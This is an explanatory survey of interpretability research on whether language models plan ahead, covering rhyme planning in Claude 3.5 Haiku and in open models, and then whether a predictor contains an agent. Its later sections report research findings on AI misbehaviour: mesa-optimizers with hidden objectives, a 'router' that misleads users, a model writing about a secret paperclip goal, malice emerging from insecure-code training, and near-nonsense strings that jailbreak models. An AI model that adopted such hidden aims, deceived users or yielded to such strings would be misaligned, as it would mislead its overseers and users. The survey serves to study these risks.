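| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
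| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column shows that the objection from Hanna and Ameisen's counting example does not apply here. In that example, a change affected later numbers only through the numbers in between. In the couplet, the last word changed even though the words in between stayed the same, so the features at the line break must have influenced it directly, and not only by changing the text before it.

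The model's last word also depends on the words already written in the line, so the model seems to improvise somewhat as well as plan. With an injected "ee" rhyme, it ended the line on "chimpanzee" when the preceding words were "like a starving", but most often on "glee" when it was free to write the whole line. The preceding words affect the ending even without any intervention, since "rabbit" had a probability of 81% after "like a starving" but ended only 22% of newly written lines.

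Suppressing the "rabbit" feature reliably stopped lines from ending on "rabbit", but the model did not always switch to "habit", the other candidate the researchers had identified. It made that switch, as Anthropic's summary describes, when the words "like a starving" were already there. In newly written lines, the share ending on "habit" fell from 34% to 26%, and more lines ended on "it", as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it".

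### The words on the way to the rhyme

To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second graph, for the word "like". In this graph, the "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons that end in a noun, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and had Haiku continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

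Injecting "green" also changed how the model built its lines. One new line had the carrot's owner "freeing it from the garden's green", and another described someone who evaded the farmer as "youthful and green". Even when the text already said "like a starving", Haiku often added a noun before "green", ending the line with "gremlin green" or "rat's green". An influence on the last word alone would not explain the added nouns.

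Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku also worked backwards when it had to solve a maths problem that was too hard for it and the user suggested an answer. The model chose the value of an intermediate step so that the calculation would lead to that answer. Here the user supplied the target, whereas in the couplet the model had to find its own.

### Where the plan is and how often steering works

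The researchers also tested whether the location of the change mattered. They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at each token of the couplet in turn. Only the change at the line break made the model likely to end on "green", which suggests that a strong push towards "green" is not enough on its own. The result also fits the graph, in which the candidate features are active only at the line break.

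They then injected "rabbit" and "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The next line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku originally wrote a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about the moon lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit". Haiku ended the lines with these words even though neither rhymes with "light".

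One of the published "rabbit" lines ends with "like a timid hare", so the feature may sometimes steer the model towards the idea of the animal without determining the exact word.

The 70% figure measures how often Haiku follows a word that the researchers supply, not how often it forms such a plan itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one.

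The changes were also much stronger than any that occur in ordinary use. To suppress a feature, the researchers typically set it to minus 10 times its original value instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need such strengths to change the output, and suspect this is because their interventions capture each mechanism only incompletely. As with other steering results, it is therefore unclear how much the features contribute at their normal strength.

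### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are success cases. They claim only that planning occurs in these examples, though they think it is probably more widespread. The method works only on prompts of up to about a hundred tokens, and understanding a single graph can take a few hours.

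Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation. The error terms influence other features, but researchers can't trace where they come from or tell what they represent. Ameisen and colleagues also tested how closely the substitute follows a real model by making the same change in a smaller, 18-layer research model and in its substitute. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. This problem affects the rhyme experiments less, since the researchers changed Haiku itself and measured the words it wrote. But they still relied on the transcoder to find the features to change.

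The method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that Haiku's answer "B" came from the option labelled B, but not how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. In the couplet, the graph shows that information passes from the line break to the last word, but not why the model attends to the line break.

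The cross-layer transcoder may also make the computation look simpler than it is. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. This makes a graph easier to read but can hide real steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with a known mechanism that such a transcoder can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. The path from the rhyme to "rabbit" may therefore have more than the three steps in the graph.

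Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for similar planning in other models. *What’s the plan?* (2026) does this with simpler methods.

### Why a predictor might plan a rhyme

Training a model to predict the next word can reward it for working out what comes later. One of the researchers gives a smaller example than rhyme planning in a comment on the forum version of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". Choosing "An" over "A" depends on working out that the next word will start with a vowel.

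The same argument applies to poems in the training text. A poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" is more likely to write "like a" before it, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the middle of the line. When the model writes a poem itself, its guess about how the line will end can serve as a plan. This would explain how a predictor could learn to plan without a separate goal of writing good poems. However, Haiku had further training after it learned to predict text, and the experiments don't show at which stage the mechanism developed.

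### One planned word or several planned lines

The features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the same time, which Lindsey and colleagues take as evidence that the model considers multiple alternatives. This shows that the model has two candidate words, but not that it compares two plans. To compare them, it would need to represent something about the line each rhyme would lead to, such as how naturally it would read, and choose a rhyme on that basis.

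The graph shows no such comparison. The model may favour "rabbit" only because the first line mentions a carrot, then find suitable words as it writes the line. The evidence from Leela has a similar gap. A test for comparison in poems could give the model two equally relevant rhymes, only one of which could end a sensible line in the poem's metre. If the model dropped the other at the line break because no suitable line led to it, it would be evaluating more than the words themselves.

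It is also unclear how a model would represent a larger plan, such as the argument of an essay. Features for single words are enough to plan a rhyme, but Lindsey and colleagues doubt that a fixed set of features could cover every complex plan. They suggest that a model might combine features to represent such a plan, but leave open how this would work.

The planned word is also a goal only in a narrow sense. It influences the next few words Haiku writes, and the experiments give no evidence that the model chose it to affect a reader or anything else outside the poem. To end a line on "rabbit", Haiku only needs to represent its own text, whereas the network in the earlier chess example would need to represent how Ana would respond to its forecast in order to use that forecast to influence her.

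## Tests of planning in open language models

Tests on open models, whose weights are public, have given conflicting results on whether planning like Claude 3.5 Haiku's is common. An earlier study measured how much next-token training encourages a model to prepare for later tokens.

### Why next-token training might produce planning

Activations at one position in a text often hold information that helps the model at later positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) give two possible explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In what they call pre-caching, the model computes information for possible use later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In what they call breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

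Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions read earlier activations through attention. An error at a later position therefore also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. If $\ell_j$ is the prediction error at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ stands for the network's weights as it uses them at position $i$, each training step follows the sum

$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

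The terms with $j > i$ train the activations at position $i$ to help predict later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without these terms. A myopic model can still use activations from earlier positions, but training never shapes them to help predict later tokens. Comparing it with an ordinary model shows how much pre-caching helps.

The first test used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position the model receives a random number $x$ and a switch. The right answer is $x$ when the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one as its number arrives. In one version the switch was on only 1% of the time, so any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. An ordinary two-layer transformer still learned to compute the sines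 in advance. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

On ordinary text, preparation mattered much less. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a prediction error of 3.28, a myopic one had 3.40, and a third model that could not read earlier positions had 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the ordinary model's benefit from earlier text. In the Pythia models, which went up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

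Pre-caching differs from planning a word. A model that stores a sine for later use is preparing, but this doesn't commit it to any later output. Conversely, even a myopic model could learn to work out a noun early when choosing between "a" and "an", because the article is the next token and depends on the noun.

### How far ahead the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how much a model's activations on a prompt reveal about its state at later tokens. They trained small GPT-style models on artificial tasks and used separate networks to compress the activations into a limited set of codes. For a prompt code $A$ and the code $B$ of the final activation at a later token, they calculated the mutual information,

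$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other.

When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but it lasted longer when they had to find a route through a network of numbered points. If the route had two points between the start and the goal, the prompt code held more information about the second point than about the first, as though the model had worked backwards from the goal.

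Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy route, and the three shared no intermediate points. When a model had found one correct route, its encoding of the prompt held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. For longer routes, the ratio was only 1.45. Training the models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

These figures are correlations, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. A model that marked every point connected to the goal would hold information about both correct routes without having compared them. The researchers did not change any activations to test which information the models used.

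### Three definitions of planning

Three groups have defined planning in ways that require such interventions. Hanna and Ameisen use the two conditions of forward and backward planning. *What's the plan?* applies similar conditions to rhymes and answers, and measures them from the text the model writes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning through individual features.

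| | The early representation | The words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | It causes the model to output a particular later word or concept | It causes the model to write a context that suits that word |
| *What’s the plan?* | Changing it changes the later rhyme or answer in the intended direction | They make the planned ending more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | The later word is among the tokens that the feature promotes most (future-token encoding) | Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one more, and the later word disappears (precursor influence) |

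The definitions differ most in what they require of the words leading up to the planned word. Suppose that suppressing a plan for "rain" changes "enduring sun and rain" to "enduring every trick". All three groups could count this as backward planning, because "sun and" makes "rain" more likely. If the original line had been "enduring lots of rain", the same change would satisfy only Nainani and colleagues' definition, because the words have changed but "lots of" could lead to almost any noun.

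### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The best evidence of planning in open models is for planning one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen had five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". The two smallest models always continued with "a", while the largest produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

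In the largest model's attribution graph, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes the article, and they activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, "an" became less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these features fivefold made "an" more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The same changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the more common article and needs no support from these features.

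To test whether the direction for "accountant" just happens to raise the score of "an", the researchers changed the planned-word features while holding all other features fixed, which left only this direct effect. It was much weaker than the full effect. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but that would not explain similar results for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. The smallest models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

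*What's the plan?* reports the same kind of preparation in all 23 models it covers. The researchers steered the models at the end of questions whose answer was, for example, "an elephant". Steering towards "whale" made the models write "whale" and "a" more often, and "an" less often.

In another test, the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if 4 out of 7 are lost, and had it continue from "Now there". It normally writes "are 3". Steering it towards the answer 1 produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. Steering worked better than usual in this example. On average, it changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

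### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

The same 23 models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on ten rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", with 105 first lines for each. To steer from one rhyme to another, they compared average activations at a single position near the end of the first line:

$$v = 1.5\,\left(\bar h_{\text{new rhyme}} - \bar h_{\text{old rhyme}}\right)$$

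They calculated each average $\bar h$ from 85 of the lines, then added $v$ at the same position in lines they had held back. One example uses two other rhymes, "-ick" and "-ain". After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally writes that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", it tends to write "enduring sun and rain".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produces the correct one. This shows that the activation at that word influences the rhyme, but a model with no plan could give the same result. It could write the second line freely, attend back to that word when it reached the end, and rhyme with the sound represented there, which steering would have replaced.

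The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 2 9B also has a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night". It was active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when the couplet was complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was no more active at the line break than on words with other rhymes.

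Even these two Gemma models seem to store a sound more readily than a particular word. When the researchers tried to steer them between "light" and "night", the probability of either word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. In Haiku, by contrast, the features at the line break represented the specific words "rabbit" and "habit".

### Whether the line prepares for its rhyme

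To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still tends to end in an "-ick" word, the remaining words must make that rhyme more likely. Some lines would end that way by chance, so the researchers compared how often the intended rhyme appeared with how often other rhymes did. For lines written normally, all 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the effect was similar for the new rhyme.

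Hanna and Ameisen found much weaker preparation in the Qwen-3 models. When the models completed 985 couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and injecting features for a different one. The two largest models they steered ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given how often the models rhyme at all.

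They next removed the last word from the line each model had written under steering and from the line it had written normally. With the steering still on, the model was equally likely to supply the new rhyme for either line. The wording of the steered line therefore set up the new rhyme no better than the wording of a line written for a different rhyme.

The two tests measure slightly different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and strong steering might produce a rhyme whatever words come before it, so their test could miss weak backward planning. The other test keeps only those words, so it can detect even slight preparation, including preparation that covers only the last two or three words.

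The Qwen models do show some preparation on that scale. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the models on fragments of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, made sense and had adapted to it, and the smaller models did worse.

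### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs suggest how a model can rhyme with very little planning. The largest model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, some features represent the sound of "stayed" and others mark the end of a line of verse. The model makes little use of these features when it starts the second line. Near the end of the second line, other features become active that signal that the line is about to end. They direct attention back to the end of the first line and bring forward the sound "-ayed", which promotes "laid".

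The researchers tested this account on couplets the models had rhymed correctly. When they suppressed the features that signal the approaching end of the line, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time. Strengthening these features near the start of the line made the rhyme appear more than two tokens early. Sometimes several rhymes appeared, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Turning just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but by less.

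A similar mechanism appears in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme. In four examples, copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but their outputs usually matter only towards the end of the second line.

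A model that fetches a rhyme may still have planned it, since Haiku also has to fetch "rabbit" from the line break. Haiku stored particular words, and suppressing "rabbit" changed its line from the fourth word on, whereas the Qwen models mostly stored a sound and used it in the last few words. That would still let them prepare for "rain" with a short phrase such as "sun and", which may be why so many models pass the test with the first line removed.

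One experiment on Gemma 3 27B comes close to separating early from late use of rhyme information. The researchers stopped the second line from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed badly only when both were blocked, although its lines led up to the rhyme best when both were available. The blocks lasted for the whole line, so they do not show when the model needs the information. Lifting them for the last two or three words would show this. If the model retrieves the rhyme late, the earlier words should be much the same as they are without the blocks.

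### Line breaks in smaller models

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public cross-layer transcoders. He injected a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break before the last line of a poem and let the models write that line. In one set of experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's rhyme did not change to match it. With "around" injected, for example, the model wrote "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the previous line.

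An injected feature might be the wrong one, so Jacopin also tried activation patching, which needs no features. He wrote pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set the rhyme for the fourth. At the line break after the third line, he replaced the activations in every layer with those from the other poem. If Gemma 2 2B had stored its planned rhyme there, the fourth line should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines with patching and 4 of 1,260 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a switch rate of 1.4%.

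The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme. However, even without patching, Gemma 2 2B gave the fourth line the rhyme its poem called for in only 28% of cases. It could also still attend to the last word of the third line, which the patch left unchanged. The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that this model stores the rhyme information at the line break, but the model could still retrieve it later from the rhyme word.

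Nainani and colleagues also found no planning in Gemma 2 2B when they gave it the carrot couplet. The instruction-tuned version answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote that word, and no feature met both criteria earlier.

### Planning in code

The same model gave different results when it wrote short Python programs. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming problems that the instruction-tuned version had solved and could classify 24 of them. The model met their criteria for planning in 13 and improvised in 11. They left out ambiguous cases, such as those where the later token was already in the prompt or where suppressing a feature produced nonsense.

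In one problem, the model has to write a program that sorts pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so this is element 1. In the sorting command, a comma after the list's name makes it possible to specify how to sort the list. When the model was about to write this comma, features that promote "1" were already active. After the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. It never wrote "1", and the program failed.

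This fits a plan to write "1", but the disappearance of "1" is weak evidence of such a plan, because closing the bracket leaves no place for "1", whatever made the model close it. As in Hanna and Ameisen's counting example, suppressing the features may affect the later token only by changing the tokens in between. A stricter test would keep the comma in place while suppressing the features, and check whether "1" still disappears. Some of the features that met both criteria also promoted mostly unrelated tokens, so they may not represent the later token.

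In a second example, the model had to find the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues report that features for the "2" in this formula helped to determine its opening bracket, and that suppressing them made the model try a different method and fail. But they trace the earliest of these features to the word "find" in the instructions, before the model has read what to find. An activation cannot depend on later words, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula at that point. It may be a general tendency towards "2" that later becomes useful.

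Nainani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which was trained only to predict text. The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still met the criteria for planning in many cases, but sometimes planned for the wrong target. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for "2" and for a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula.

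The Haiku experiments left open whether planning mechanisms come from predicting text or from later training. Results from the open models suggest that predicting text is enough to produce at least the short plans. The base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the instruction-tuned ones at choosing "an", although they were worse at choosing "is". *What's the plan?* tested 23 models, including both base and instruction-tuned ones, and found that instruction tuning usually strengthened the effects but was not necessary for them.

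### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. Larger Qwen models chose "an" and "is" correctly more often, and steering their rhymes succeeded more often. Jacopin's models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, whereas the two that responded strongly to steering at the line break have 9 and 27 billion. However, steering at the line break had no pronounced effect in several other models with 8 billion parameters or more, including one with 32 billion, and *What’s the plan?* reports planning in models with only 1 billion. Jacopin also found slightly stronger effects in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion, though both effects were tiny.

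The results depend more on where researchers intervene. Most of the positive results on rhyme in small models come from steering at the last word of the first line, which even a model that doesn't plan ahead must use to produce a rhyme. The negative results come from steering at the line break. When the same researchers tried both places, most of their models responded strongly only at the last word. The studies' findings on this point are therefore largely consistent, but they differ on whether to call the effect planning.

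The methods of finding features also differ. Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for his models, so he searched for features that directly promote rhyme words. Such features are likely to make a model output the word immediately, as happened at the line break. A plan would need features that affect the output only at the end of the line. The patching experiment avoids this problem, but he ran it on only one model.

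Results can also depend heavily on which feature a researcher injects and how strongly. In one Qwen model, Jacopin raised the target word's probability 3.5-fold with one feature and 33,860-fold with another, though still only to 0.9%. The best strength varied from 1 to 25 between his experiments, so a negative result at a single strength may mean little.

Finally, the studies set different standards for backward planning. The test with the first line removed counts any preparation in the line, however late. Hanna and Ameisen required a steered line to suit its new rhyme better than the original line did, and their models mostly failed. Nainani and colleagues required only that the words change, so some of their 13 planned programs might not pass either of the other tests.

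By the stricter standards, open models plan a word or a short phrase ahead, but there is only weak evidence that they choose a particular word and build a whole line towards it. None of these studies covers a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Activation patching and steering with average activations do not need a transcoder, so researchers could use both on much larger open models to find out whether any stores its rhymes as Haiku does.

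## Whether these findings show an agent inside the predictor

A network that plans a rhyme, or keeps track of what Carla believes is in the cup, does some of what an agent does. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) requires more. It roughly defines an agent as something that has preferences about future states, reasons about the consequences of its actions, and behaves in ways that bring about the states it prefers. In chess, Ana meets this definition if she wants to win, sees that taking a pawn would lose her the queen, and leaves the pawn alone for that reason.

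### Agents and optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a related idea, the optimizer, by how a system works inside. By this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Behaviour alone can't establish this. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching, and the cap represents no objective. Similarly, training searches for weights that give low prediction error, but the resulting network need not search for anything.

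If a trained network runs such a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer. The term means the whole network, not an agent inside it. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching the doors in a set of mazes, and every door is red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things, and only a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door would show which. Similarly, a predictor that is a mesa-optimizer might aim at accurate predictions, or at something that only correlated with accuracy in the training text.

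A network could meet either definition without meeting the other. One that drafted ten endings for a couplet and kept the one that scored best for sound and sense would be an optimizer, even though its objective concerned only the poem. Conversely, a network might take an action because it foresees that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers, without comparing that action with any others. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals.

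### The simulator view

On one view, any aims that show up in a language model's text belong to the characters it portrays. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to a player of twenty questions who answers without first choosing an object. Each answer rules out some possibilities, and if the guesser gives up, the player can name any object that fits the answers so far. They suggest that the chatbot treats characters the same way, keeping a range of possible roles open and narrowing it as the conversation goes on.

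This view resembles the earlier mixture over possible restaurant reviewers, in which each new detail shifts the weight between Mia and Ben. It describes the model's output and, as the paper states explicitly, is not meant to imply that the network represents the characters internally. The view is therefore compatible with the persona directions that researchers have found, but does not depend on them.

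It also lets people talk in the ordinary way about what characters want. A reader can say that a detective wants to solve a case without attributing that wish to the page the story is printed on. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that describing a model's behaviour as role play lets people use such language "with a degree of impunity".

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues build on this view in their persona selection model, and credit the general idea to janus, Andreas and Shanahan, among others. According to this model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training, the later training that makes it a chatbot, refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, users then mostly interact with the Assistant, which relates to the network roughly as a character does to an author.

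The model predicts that training a chatbot on an answer to a question will make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This fits the finding that training on bad car-maintenance advice leads to malicious answers on other subjects. Another network, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the 19th century.

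One objection is that supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a network trained on it might have become careless without becoming malicious. Suppose that one programmer in 1,000 is malicious, and that malicious programmers leave a certain security hole ten times as often as others do. One program with that hole raises the odds of malice from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. If the network treats three such programs as independent evidence about a single author, the odds rise to about 1:1. So the persona selection model predicts the direction of the change more clearly than its size. The objection is weaker for the bird names, since few modern writers use them.

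Changing the prompt gives a more controlled comparison. When the user in the training data explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes a network broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues explain that complying with a request is not evidence of bad character. But the network may simply have learned to write insecure code when asked, which would also leave its other answers unchanged.

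Chatbots also make some mistakes that seem to come from human characters or from fiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal of AIs in stories about machines taking over. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded any of these mistakes.

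Other mistakes don't resemble those of any character. Models have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself twice about whether 3 + 5 is 8. Strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with harmful requests, although no plausible assistant would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute these cases to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't portray a competent chemist. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the persona selection model harder to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a poor portrayal.

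Evidence from inside networks also supports the model. The toxic persona feature, persona vectors and the Assistant Axis all seem to derive largely from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues warn that representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those a network learns later. Researchers would then mostly find the earlier ones, even if the later ones mattered just as much. In one study, features that appeared only after post-training made up less than 1% of the total, but the true share could be higher if such features are harder to find.

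### Aims behind the character

Even if the Assistant explains most of a chatbot's behaviour, the network might have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and can use it to pursue its own aims, which need not be human. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

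The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training teaches the network a simple rule for switching between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the chatbot as a whole misleads the user even though neither character is lying, so a probe for a character's dishonesty might find nothing.

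The Assistant plausibly accounts for most goal-directed behaviour, because a pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, and training can probably reuse that ability more easily than it can build a new one. But networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights, without human examples to imitate. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore develop without a character, and longer post-training gives it more opportunity to do so.

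The most interesting evidence comes from a coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says that a coin will decide the model's task. Heads means a probability problem about dice, and tails means a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, the model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%.

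A pure predictor of ordinary text would not do this, so post-training must have changed more than the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, that the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers' words, or that the network may have learned to expect stories to go the way the Assistant would like. In cases like the poisoning program, the network might also have learned to avoid words that lead towards harmful text. It would need to connect "tails" with the harmful task to do this, but it would not need any preference about what happens outside the text.

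### Why a good predictor can be a poor agent

Predicting agents may not be enough to produce a capable agent, because the best predictor may not make the best decisions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* gives two reasons. The first is the problem in the card game described earlier, where the predictor opens with a heart because it predicts that later play will be as poor as in its training data. The second, auto-suggestive delusion, arises when the people in the data knew something that the predictor can't observe.

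Suppose an expert trader always knows whether a share will rise or fall. The predictor is shown only the trades and the profits that follow, and correctly learns that the expert's purchases make money. When it trades for itself, it buys or sells at random, then treats its own purchase as evidence that the price will rise. It predicts a profit every time but loses money half the time. A language model may do something similar if it guesses that a paper's author is called Maxwell and then treats the guess as a fact.

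A larger network or more of the same data would not solve either problem, because the predictions about the original players and traders are already correct. Training the network on the results of its own actions can. If $\pi_k(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ after $k$ rounds of training, and $R = 1$ means success, the next round gives

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) = p_{\pi_k}(a \mid s, R = 1)$$

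The paper proves that repeating this step leads to an optimal way of acting if the task is finite, success depends only on the final step, and every action has some chance of being tried at the start.

The card game shows why. If the original players choose at random, opening with a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time and opening with a heart succeeds half the time. The first round of training therefore gives the diamond a probability of 1/3. The network also learns to follow a diamond with two more, which always wins. From then on, a diamond opening succeeds twice as often as a heart opening, so each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1.

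In an experiment with noughts and crosses, a small transformer predicted the moves of winning players. When it moved first against a random opponent, its average score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games.

These results show what a network does but not how it does it. A network that always plays three diamonds could be following a fixed habit, without searching or representing a goal. But the results suggest that a network learns to pursue an outcome effectively more from feedback on its own actions than from predicting other agents. Pretraining on text provides no such feedback, whereas post-training often does.

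### Unspoken concepts and the Jacobian lens

To find out what post-training changes inside a network, researchers need to read more than its answers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later:

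$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

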